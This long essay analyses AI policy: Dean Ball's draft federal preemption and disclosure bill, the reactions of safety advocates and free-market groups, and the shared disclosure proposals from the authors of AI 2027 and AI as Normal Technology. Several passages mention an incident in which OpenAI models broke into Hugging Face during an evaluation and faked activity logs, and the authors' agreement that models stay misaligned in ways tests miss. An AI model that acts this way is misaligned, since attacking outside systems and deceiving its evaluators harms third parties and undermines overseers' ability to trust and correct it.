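On October 2, 2025, three days after Newsom signed SB 53, Dean Ball published a draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025). The bill would require large AI developers to disclose how they manage risk. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from regulating developers in four subject areas. Ball wrote it alone, and no AI safety advocate signed it. He explained it in an essay, *Be It Enacted*, published by Hyperdimensional and the Foundation for American Innovation.

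### Why Ball wanted a temporary bar

Ball had favored preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, since at least the fight over SB 1047. In June 2024, Ball and Rozenshtein argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that any regulation of AI models themselves should come from the federal government. By October 2025, it was clear that Congress would not grant preemption without getting something in return. In July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that would have put almost no federal rules in their place. President Trump called for a federal framework that month with Ball in the audience, but Ball wrote that his doubts about the politics had only grown since he left government.

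Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, had pointed out that preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules, and Ball accepted that no such agreement existed for AI. He still wanted preemption because of the number of state bills. Even if the bills did not contradict one another, he thought they would distract developers and limit the technology, and that nobody could know in advance whether the limits were wise. He suspected that states were so eager to regulate AI because courts had blocked many of their attempts to regulate social media.

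That theory about the states' motives does not show that their laws do harm. Bullock replied in *AI Federalism* (2025) that most of the bills will never pass and that the state AI laws in force place no significant burden on developers. He called the fear of overregulation speculative, like fears about future AI systems. The comparison is awkward for Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 for regulating before anyone had shown a harm. But Bullock conceded that bad early rules can be hard to undo, which is a reason to preempt early, and Ball proposed only a three-year pause.

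### Liability stays with the courts

The bill leaves people's right to sue AI companies largely as it is. Ball argued that the common law, the judge-made rules on negligence and similar wrongs, already applies to AI, so he saw no need for a new liability law, at least for the next few years. Internet services, by contrast, have traditionally escaped much of the common law because a 1996 statute, Section 230, shields them.

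*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Ball's earlier plan, in which government-licensed private governance bodies would oversee developers, and those in good standing would have a safe harbor from liability. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball had allowed that the safe harbor might stop at some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. By dropping the safe harbor, Ball moved closer to people such as Ramakrishnan who want ordinary negligence law to apply.

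Instead of the safe harbor, Ball wrote an instruction that judges "should consider" how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control" over it, meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the copy to commit fraud, and a victim sues the company. The judge should take into account that the company could not alter that copy. If the fraud ran through the company's own website, the company's control would count against it. Neither fact decides the case, because the bill creates no presumption, defense or new ground for a lawsuit. The provision mildly favors developers of open models, whom Ball had tried to protect from SB 1047.

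### Who would have to publish a model spec

The bill has two disclosure duties with different thresholds. The first requires a developer to publish a model spec if it makes a language model designed primarily for children, or if it averages at least 25 million monthly users over twelve months and minors may foreseeably use its products. The user count covers only people in the United States who log in or connect through the developer's API, and it includes users of affiliated companies.

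The spec must set out the model's goals, the rules that no customer or user can override, and the model's usual behavior on sensitive topics. It must also state whose instructions take priority in a conflict and how the developer uses the document in training. The developer must keep every earlier version online with a list of changes and the reasons for them. An annex on minors must describe age checks, parental controls, test results, and the measures that prevent sexual content, assistance with self-harm, and unlawful contact. The redaction rules are close to SB 53's.

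Ball credited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert with the idea of using model specs in policy. He also drew on a Trump executive order against "woke AI" in government, which he had helped write. He thought model specs covered what worries American families most, such as how a chatbot responds to a child who talks about suicide. The law would require the company to publish its own answer but would not prescribe one.

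The rule for children's products applies to developers of any size. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as its developer, so a two-person start-up that adapts an open model to tell bedtime stories would have to produce the full document and annex. This conflicts with the bill's opening section, which says that the transparency measures apply only to the largest developers. A company that builds an app on someone else's unmodified model would have no obligations under the rule.

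### Who would have to publish a safety framework

The second duty applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the preceding 36 months. Ball and Ramakrishnan had earlier used the same figure for a single year. A company that spends $350 million annually would reach the new threshold by the end of its third year, with $1.05 billion, but would never have met the old one. The earlier wording counted planned spending, so it would have immediately covered a new company with a first-year budget of $1.2 billion. Under the bill, the duty does not apply until the company has spent $1 billion, and the company then has 120 days to comply from the time its audited accounts show this. Unlike the earlier wording, the bill also adds up the spending of affiliates, and it treats holding 25 percent of a company's votes as control.

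Ball wrote that he chose two thresholds so that companies would not have to publish documents that make no sense for their business. His examples were Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, and Safe Superintelligence, which intends to release nothing until it has built a superintelligent system. OpenAI, a large lab with a popular product, would have to publish both documents.

| | Model spec | Safety framework | Compared with SB 53 |
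|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Likely, in Ball's view | Unlikely | No duties unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations |
| Safe Superintelligence | No, while it has no product | Yes, once it has spent $1 billion in 36 months | No duties until it starts such a training run, then only the lower tier's |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | All the duties of a large frontier developer |

Ball gave no user figures for Character.AI. If much of its audience is abroad or does not log in, it could fall below 25 million users and would then need a spec only if its product were designed primarily for children. The result for Safe Superintelligence is more important, since SB 53 is weak on companies that do advanced research and sell nothing. Ball wrote that the public obviously has an interest in how such a company handles the risks of superintelligence. AI safety advocates had been making that argument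 for years.

The framework resembles the one in SB 53, but Ball asked for provisions that SB 53 lacks, including criteria for stopping training or deployment, a separation between the staff who evaluate models and the staff who sell them, and an account of how far outsiders could reproduce the company's tests. Bullock judged the requirements slightly stronger than those in existing state law. Ball's definition of a catastrophe starts at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in SB 53.

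The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce both duties. Failing to publish would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the agency could seek civil penalties and court orders. Companies would have 180 days after enactment to publish their first documents, and 30 days to correct minor defects.

### What remained of the measures proposed with Kokotajlo

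The bill would require a model spec, one of the four measures in Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 op-ed, and it describes the requirement in more detail than the op-ed did. A frontier developer without a mass product would not have to write one.

Ball's bill defines five kinds of "critical safety incident". One is the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold in its developer's framework, which is the event Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to announce. But the bill contains no separate duty to report an incident to anyone. It only requires a framework to "specify external-reporting commitments", with faster reporting where death or serious injury is imminent and a time limit for other incidents. The company chooses the recipient and the time limit, so it could comply by promising to inform a private evaluator within ninety days.

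The company also might not have to keep that promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework. Ball's bill lists what a framework must contain and when the company must publish it, but does not require the company to follow it. The FTC could probably argue that breaking a published commitment deceives the public, as it has done with companies that broke their privacy policies. That argument would depend on the agency's existing powers and its willingness to use them.

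In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Under the bill, a loss of control counts as an incident if it causes property loss, which the break-in arguably did. Deception of a developer counts only "outside an evaluation context", so the faked activity logs would not have qualified. They probably would under SB 53, which has a narrower exception for evaluations. Even if the attack was an incident under the bill, OpenAI would have had to file only whatever report its own framework promised.

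The bill drops safety cases, and it has no equivalent of the report that SB 53 requires when a company releases a new model. Readers would learn how a company tests its models in general, but not what it found when it tested a particular one. The framework must include a schedule, set by the company, for publishing "high-level assessments" of risks from internal use.

The draft has no whistleblower protection. This is its strangest omission, because Ball had called such protection essential in a system without government audits, and his bill does not provide for audits. The FTC would have no obvious way to discover that a published framework was false. A sponsor could have added a clause from SB 53 without changing the rest of the bargain. Ball did not explain the omission in his essay.

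### What the states would lose

Under Ball's draft, no state or city could "adopt or enforce" a law for three years if it places new substantive obligations on AI developers in any of four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The ban would apply only to the extent that a law regulates how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States could still regulate the people who use AI, for example by prohibiting a therapist from relying on a chatbot or a school from buying one. They could also apply general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and crime.

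The third area, "disclosure mandates", affects SB 53. These mandates include requirements to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations or safety assessments, which make up most of what SB 53 requires companies to publish. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws are covered, but "enforce" suggests that Ball meant to suspend them. He confirmed the general intention when a reader of Hyperdimensional asked about the scope. He answered that a federal law on a topic traditionally displaces state laws on the same topic, and that several conflicting disclosure rules would be worse than one. He added that a badly written disclosure rule can become a way of dictating conduct, as he thought some climate reporting laws had.

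Other parts of SB 53 would probably survive. Its ban on retaliating against whistleblowers is employment law, which is outside the four areas. Read literally, Ball's text would apparently even let a state pass a law like SB 1047 that prohibited the release of dangerous models, because such a law is not a disclosure mandate and does not concern pricing, discrimination or mental health. The text would therefore protect developers from duties to publish safety information but leave them exposed to stricter ones. Ball may not have intended this, since he wrote that he was trying to cover every field where premature state laws were likely, and he named bioweapons among the subjects that states might take up.

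Bullock thought the mental health category was far too broad. He believed Ball was aiming at laws on AI therapy, but the text covers any psychological harm arising from an AI system's design, including compulsive use and the risk of self-harm. The category would stop a state from requiring chatbot developers to build in protections for suicidal users, while Ball's spec rule would only make the companies describe them. Readers of Hyperdimensional objected to the pricing category, and one asked why anyone would want to stop states from regulating a practice that strikes many people as predatory.

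Still, Bullock found that the draft defined which laws it would displace much better than other public proposals did, and that it struck "approximately the correct balance" between overregulation and hasty preemption. He took no position on whether the trade was a good one, but he thought the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal rules that replace state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a history of preemption in emerging technologies, similarly found that Congress does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement. Ball's bill meets this standard for disclosure, but it has no federal rule on discrimination or pricing, and its only provision on mental health is the annex about minors.

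### Leicht's argument for a deal

A week later, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, urged AI safety advocates to negotiate. He argued that both camps were about to lose influence, so each would get better terms from the other now than from anyone else later. He did not claim that Ball's terms were good enough.

Leicht's reasoning starts from voters, who were beginning to care about AI because of jobs and children's safety. Like most people, he expected this to strengthen safety advocates against their old opponents, since public suspicion of AI favors regulation. But he thought it would also move the debate to subjects where neither camp mattered much. Unions and child safety groups had gladly joined safety advocates to defeat the moratorium because it threatened laws that each group valued. They had no reason to work on rules about catastrophic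 risk when they could get a bill about jobs or children without the safety advocates.

Leicht considered the reply that safety advocates could stay in the coalition and add their measures to other groups' bills. He answered that legislators cut clauses without strong supporters when a bill nears passage, and that money would make this worse. Leading the Future, a political fund started with $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and others, could not defeat a popular child safety bill, but it could get a clause on frontier AI removed. It could also warn congressional offices not to talk to safety groups, whose cause few voters knew about. Donors to the safety side could not protect every legislator who received such a warning.

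SB 53 is some evidence for both sides. A coalition that included safety advocates got a law passed specifically about frontier AI, but the legislature cut independent audits from the bill after industry objected, which is the kind of loss Leicht predicted.

Leicht asked for more than Ball had offered because the bill mainly gave safety advocates a national version of SB 53, a law they already had. Congress seemed unlikely to override that law, so they would not abandon their allies to save it. Leicht thought the federal side would need to include at least "fairly hands-off pre-deployment testing or minimal entity-based regulation". In return, safety advocates would have to accept preemption that reached well beyond frontier safety and could not add provisions on other harms.

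Ball had already proposed company-based coverage with Ramakrishnan and used a spending threshold in his bill, so that part of Leicht's demand concerned what companies must do, not which companies the law covers. Pre-deployment testing was harder for Ball to accept because he believed that prescriptive rules on how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. His bill requires companies only to describe their tests. He and Leicht might have agreed on a requirement to test that let each company choose its method.

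Leicht also advised secrecy. He warned that if safety groups openly offered to bargain and the talks failed, their allies would remember it and the other side would think them desperate. He suggested that people with fewer commitments work out the terms first. Larger organizations could then voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill. This may be realistic advice about Washington, but it is a strange way to agree on a transparency law. Unions or civil rights groups that discovered it would have good reason to feel deceived.

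In a second essay a week later, Leicht addressed the other camp, the "tech right", his term for the technology investors and executives around the Trump White House. He argued that their influence came from expertise and money, not voters, so it would shrink as AI became a campaign issue. He expected populist Republicans to replace them and to be worse for both safety and growth. He admitted that many safety advocates disagreed, partly because populists such as Senator Josh Hawley had sponsored stronger safety bills, but he doubted that such senators would keep those positions if they had to govern.

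### Safety advocates who refused

Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, whose title reversed Leicht's, described the AI safety world as "abuzz" with the question of whether to accept the proposal. Leicht wrote in his second essay that the response to Ball's draft and to his own argument had been broad and positive, but that people on the safety side were wary of the tech right and hoped it would soon fail politically.

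Most of those who refused did so because they had not yet seen a federal framework worth giving up state authority for, not because they wanted states to regulate AI forever. Nomads Vagabonds' *Friendly Fire* observed that most people in AI safety would also prefer a coherent federal framework to separate state laws.

On December 2, 2025, while Republicans in Congress were trying to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, Ball's former co-author Kokotajlo signed a letter from whistleblower organizations to congressional leaders rejecting such a trade. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the podcast host Nathan Labenz also signed. The letter, published by Transparency International U.S. as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), opposed any measure that would displace state AI laws. It supported a pending federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but said that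 such protections "must never be traded for preemption".

The signatories reasoned that protecting whistleblowers who report violations would do little if Congress removed the rules a company could violate. They also feared that preemption would end SB 53's protection for some employees who warn of a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law. They distrusted the motives of the companies asking for uniform rules because those companies had consistently opposed federal legislation.

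The letter was not a reply to Ball's draft, and only some of its arguments apply to it. The four areas the draft preempts do not include SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so the protection for warnings about catastrophic danger would probably stand. But an employee could no longer report a breach of SB 53's publication rules as a violation of an enforceable state law, which is the signatories' main point. Ball's bill was also worse than the trade they rejected, because it offered no whistleblower protection in exchange. The signatories accepted that Congress could enact uniform standards, but they refused a trade in which the states lost the power to go further.

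Safety advocates' views had not softened much by 2026. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed parts of a White House proposal that year but could not support it, because it overrode state laws in the most important areas and replaced them with almost nothing.

### Those who saw no reason to pay

Many opponents of state regulation wanted preemption but did not think they should have to accept disclosure requirements in return. Two weeks before Ball published his draft, Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly on a national framework (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). At the end of October, scholars at the International Center for Law & Economics, another free-market group, advised the White House to practice "strategic forbearance" (ICLE 2025). They argued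 that prescriptive rules might stifle AI before anyone knew what it could do, and that mismatched federal rules and differing state laws were the main barriers to useful AI. People who see new federal duties as part of the problem are unlikely to offer them in exchange for preemption.

Others thought they could win preemption without giving anything in return. Leicht summarized the attitude as "why compromise, when we hold all the cards". Their allies held the technology posts in the White House, and political funds were ready for the 2026 elections. Core Points' *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* reports that influential advocates of preemption also argued that state AI laws violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states, and that existing federal law already deals with fraud and discrimination. If courts agreed,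 Congress would not need to make a trade. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and many in the industry cheered.

Core Points, a Substack newsletter, offers a less flattering explanation. It argues that AI companies would prefer no rules but can tolerate a patchwork of state laws, so they complain about the patchwork without giving up anything to end it. Its best evidence is from 2022, when a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a national privacy law that would have displaced state laws, and the technology and advertising industries opposed it over its terms. Its other evidence, that investment in AI start-ups rose 85 percent in 2025 to $211 billion, is weaker, since investment might have grown faster without state laws, and most of those laws had hardly begun to apply. The newsletter also acknowledges that the industry is divided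 and that some optimists about AI wanted SB 53 to be a federal model, a position close to Ball's.

The refusal to accept disclosure requirements in exchange for preemption hurt the effort to pass it. In November, Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* warned that time for a deal was running out. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that preemption without a meaningful federal standard was politically hopeless. Ball had recognized this in October, but as a private citizen he could not commit the companies or the White House to the disclosure requirements in his draft.

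### What the trade was worth

Ball's draft would have required little new work from frontier developers, because the leading companies already wrote safety frameworks and SB 53 was about to make them publish these anyway. Ball called transparency "as modest a cost to bear" as one could hope for in exchange for three years of preemption. A large lab would have gained relief from state rules on chatbots and discrimination, and a federal agency would have been its only regulator on disclosure. But it would not have gained protection from lawsuits, so some companies might have preferred to hold out for more.

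AI safety advocates would have gained mandatory model specs, coverage of secretive companies such as Safe Superintelligence, published criteria for stopping training, and a disclosure duty in permanent federal law that no state legislature could repeal. But they would have lost the reports that SB 53 requires at each release, and probably also its summaries of internal-use risks and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The bill would therefore have left them with weaker reporting requirements than they had won in California three days earlier. Leicht was right that they needed something more, but his proposed testing rule would have supplied the missing information only if companies also had to publish the results.

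Three of the four barred areas matter chiefly to civil rights groups, consumer advocates and parents, who were outside the bargain. Safety advocates would have been giving up their allies' laws in exchange for disclosure, which explains the resistance better than any clause on frontier AI. The choice of areas was also an obstacle in the Senate. Bullock calculated that supporters of preemption needed seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can block a bill, and Democratic senators were likely to care about those three areas.

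The end of the three years may seem the best part of the offer for safety advocates, because the bar on state laws would expire automatically while the duties to publish specs and frameworks would stay in force. Nothing else in the bill displaces state law, so states could then add to the federal duties. California could enforce the suspended parts of SB 53 again without reenacting them. Other states would need longer, because the bill forbids them even to adopt a law in the four areas during the three years. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, so the wait for a new law would be closer to four years.

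How much the three-year bar matters depends on when one expects dangerous AI. If the bill had become law in January 2026, the bar would have lasted until January 2029. Waiting that long would matter little to someone who thinks powerful systems are decades away, but someone who shares Kokotajlo's expectations would lose state disclosure law when it would matter most, and states' freedom to legislate afterward would do little to make up for that. Bullock made a similar point without a forecast, noting that ChatGPT had not existed three years before he wrote, and suggested two years as safer.

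Congress might also extend the temporary bar past its sunset, as it did with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a three-year moratorium on certain internet taxes that it passed in 1998, renewed several times and made permanent in 2016. Companies would have three years to show that nothing terrible had happened without state rules. Safety advocates could use the published frameworks as evidence and demand stronger federal duties in exchange for renewal. Bullock objects that preempting first and legislating later weakens Congress's incentive to reach a bargain. That objection has less force against a bill that already contains federal duties and forces Congress to revisit the subject.

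In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would displace state laws on AI development for three years, the same term Ball proposed, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Public accounts do not establish that they took the term from Ball.

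## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Three weeks before Daniel Kokotajlo signed the letter against trading away state AI laws, he published a joint statement with two critics of his forecasts. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk on November 12, 2025, lists eleven points that both sides accept. Five are predictions about AI, and the other six mostly concern how to handle it. The two sides disagree sharply about the 2030s, but they endorsed the same disclosure rules, some of them stronger than those Kokotajlo had proposed with Dean Ball. They were not negotiating over a bill, so neither side had to give anything up.

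### The two forecasts

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a scenario of about fifty pages that proceeds year by year and then month by month. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that each step was the group's best guess at what would follow from the last. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research in 2027. Partial automation speeds progress only moderately, because the research people still do holds back the rest. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates dramatically. The group expects this to lead to superintelligence, meaning systems better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

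Two weeks later, by coincidence, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the opposing forecast, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained much only after reorganizing their buildings and workforce around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons, since companies have to turn new capabilities into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. They cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

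They do not think automated research would change this, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, called the disagreement "paradigmatic" in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to make these obstacles irrelevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI did begin improving itself.

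The two sides disagree much less about the next few years. Their joint essay uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the normal-technology view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. All five expected that it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen agreed with this "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. By August 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median back to about 2028, so he apparently abandoned the shared prediction within nine months. The policy points are more durable because the five hoped legislators would act on them whatever the timeline.

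### How they wrote it

The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. Kapoor, Larsen and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended, looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft from conversations at CSET, at the Curve conference, and elsewhere. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

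The byline lists Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, three of the five people who wrote AI 2027. The other two, Alexander and Romeo Dean, did not sign. Carlini appears only in a note at the end, but the note refers to the rest as "the other authors", which implies that he was one too.

In September 2025, while the joint statement was being written, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that mixing the two worldviews could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They were not looking for a middle position, and considered common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs.

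### Skeptics who are not free-market advocates

Kapoor and Narayanan share one position with the opponents of SB 1047. They wrote in April 2025 that skeptics of catastrophic risk had formed a camp during the fight over the bill. In their experience, many scholars in that camp thought the state was overstepping its legitimate authority, since it would restrict people on the basis of premises that they did not accept. Kapoor and Narayanan thanked Ball, among many others, for comments on drafts.

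AI as Normal Technology opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licenses to build it or banning the publication of model weights. It argues that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. It also argues that if the limits did work, a few companies would supply everyone, and a flaw in one model could expose every product built on it.

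Narayanan and Kapoor have little else in common with Ball or R Street. They worry less about AI escaping control than about companies and governments using it to increase inequality, surveillance and their own power. They want stronger social safety nets and suggest taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism. They also call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false tradeoff". They are therefore not deregulation-minded analysts. The joint statement belongs with the other cases because they support mandatory disclosure even though they doubt that AI calls for drastic intervention, which was one of the main disputes in 2024. The statement is much weaker evidence of whether free-market groups would support disclosure.

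"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means strengthening society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It separates measures that would help however AI develops from those that would help only if AI is a normal technology. Promoting open models and competition is in the second group because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. The first group includes transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, legal protection for researchers and more technical expertise in government. The paper therefore endorsed most of the joint essay's disclosure measures seven months before the essay appeared, though its examples did not include audits.

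AI as Normal Technology calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle the question. It compares the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Disclosure could help resolve the uncertainty about misalignment, so even people who think the danger is probably imaginary have a reason to support disclosure.

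### What they want companies to disclose

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the law should require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures. The October 2024 op-ed by Ball and Kokotajlo had accepted voluntary commitments as a substitute. The joint essay also calls for developers to publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe to use, much like the op-ed's safety cases, and for stronger whistleblower protection. It is less specific about whistleblowers than the op-ed, which had pointed to the text of SB 1047. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 six weeks before the essay appeared, but Kapoor and colleagues did not say whether that law's whistleblower protections were enough.

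Independent audits, which Ball and Kokotajlo had left out, are the most important addition. Kapoor and colleagues want auditors to evaluate the safety of AI systems regularly during training and at the end of it. California had considered less demanding audits in SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which would only have checked whether a company followed the bill or its own protocol. An auditor who examines the system itself can find it unsafe even if the company has followed a weak plan. Audits during training might also have given outsiders a view of Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff began using it.

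The five did not say who would pay the auditors or what would happen if an auditor found a problem. They also agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations do not detect. An auditor's approval would therefore be weak evidence of safety, so they advised treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. Legislators have since had to settle such details in some bills that include audits.

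Unlike the op-ed, the essay also proposes safe harbors for independent researchers. These would protect outsiders who test a company's models in good faith, whereas Ball's earlier safe harbor idea would have protected developers from lawsuits. Kapoor had already asked Congress for a safe harbor for researchers in a memo with Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*. They argued that AI companies deter independent researchers from exposing flaws.

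The last of the eleven points concerns secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to automate their own research, and all five agreed that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret. They want the public to learn quickly about trends in capability, the rules companies try to instill in their models (a model spec), safety incidents, evaluation results, and the techniques companies use to align and control their systems. Publishing alignment and control techniques goes beyond the op-ed, which mostly let companies keep their methods private. Kokotajlo's side had already argued against secret development earlier in 2025, when the AI Futures Project posted "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical".

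The joint essay covers more ground than the op-ed but would be harder to turn into law. It names no threshold for who is covered, no agency, no deadline and no penalty, and it does not discuss what companies may redact.

### Whether one policy suits both forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor had made the case for shared policies in April 2025. They thought ordinary compromise between the two worldviews was unlikely to work, because a measure against one danger can worsen another. Licensing might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, and releasing models openly would spread power but might make available a system that nobody could control. They advised policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Transparency was their example of a measure that needs no compromise.

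This argument is convincing for published reports. If Kokotajlo is right, a report that AI has begun to speed up research may be the only warning the public gets. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the same reports will show researchers which failures occur in practice, at a modest cost to a few large companies. Reports may also help show which forecast is right, something neither side can demonstrate now.

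The argument is weaker for audits during training. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so on their view an audit of a half-trained model would examine a system that cannot yet do much harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this view, because the models responsible were undergoing an internal evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving a model the tools to attack computers is a kind of deployment. But "deployment" would then include much of what happens inside an AI company, and auditors would still need to work there.

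A larger difficulty is that the two sides would draw different conclusions from what companies disclosed. Suppose a company reported that its new model had outperformed its own engineers on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider that test important evidence of how close companies are to automating research. Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests measure the real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The five recorded this disagreement in the essay. If a company reported that a model had deceived its testers, Kapoor and Narayanan would treat this as an important engineering problem, while the other three expect control methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

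The two groups would also want governments to respond differently. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against restricting what companies can release. They acknowledged that AI might help hackers and put hospitals, schools and power grids at risk. But they preferred to pay for finding and fixing those institutions' weaknesses, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Kokotajlo's group would slow the companies down. The joint essay calls for governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. It does not recommend a response if they find one, which would leave the two groups less time to settle their disagreement.

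A reader of Asterisk Magazine asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The essay gives no answer, though the five said they were developing measures that could distinguish the two futures early. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform parts of the economy. If both sides agreed beforehand on what a given result would mean, disclosure could resolve some of the dispute.

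### The access that Kokotajlo's group wants

The policy proposals of Kokotajlo's group went beyond the joint essay. Shortly after the essay appeared, the group published a guest post by Marsh, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, on its blog and promised in an introductory note a much more comprehensive "positive vision for AGI". It published that vision in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a project led by Larsen. In this scenario, Congress passes an ordinary transparency law in 2027, but the main step is an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that such a transparency law matters but "doesn't really change the situation", because companies and countries would still be racing.

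Under the agreement, companies would do all new AI research and training in special data centers. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would make sure that the centers logged and published what happened there. The group calls this "total research transparency". Model weights and some training data would remain secret. To make weights hard to steal, the centers would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days. Everything that left would go into a public database. Most data centers that only answer customers' requests would stay as private as they are now.

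Kokotajlo has put his name to three disclosure proposals in two years, each asking for more than the last:

| | Op-ed with Ball (2024) | Joint essay (2025) | AI 2040 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | A notice, possibly anonymous, when a model reaches the developer's own threshold | Prompt public information on capability trends | Public logs of training |
| Training methods | Mostly secret | Alignment and control techniques public | Almost entirely public |
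| Outside researchers | No provision | Legal protection for testing models | Can buy computing time and experiment on unfinished models |
| Outside checks | Whistleblowers | Independent auditors and whistleblowers | Inspectors from several countries, and anyone who reads the logs |

Kokotajlo argues that open records would let anyone check a safety claim, whereas a government regulator may lack expertise or fall under a company's influence. Open records would also expose a company that secretly trained a chatbot to favor its own political views, and would help other firms catch up, so that power over AI does not become concentrated in one country. He cites the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI released only a few details at a time.

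The group admits that publishing research would also help anyone running a secret project. It estimates, very roughly, that about two-thirds of new algorithms would leak under this plan, compared with about 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed sites. It accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. It also expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to object, and it worries that companies might avoid research into their models' misbehavior if they could not hide the results. The joint essay's call to publish evaluation results would create the same incentive, though a weaker one.

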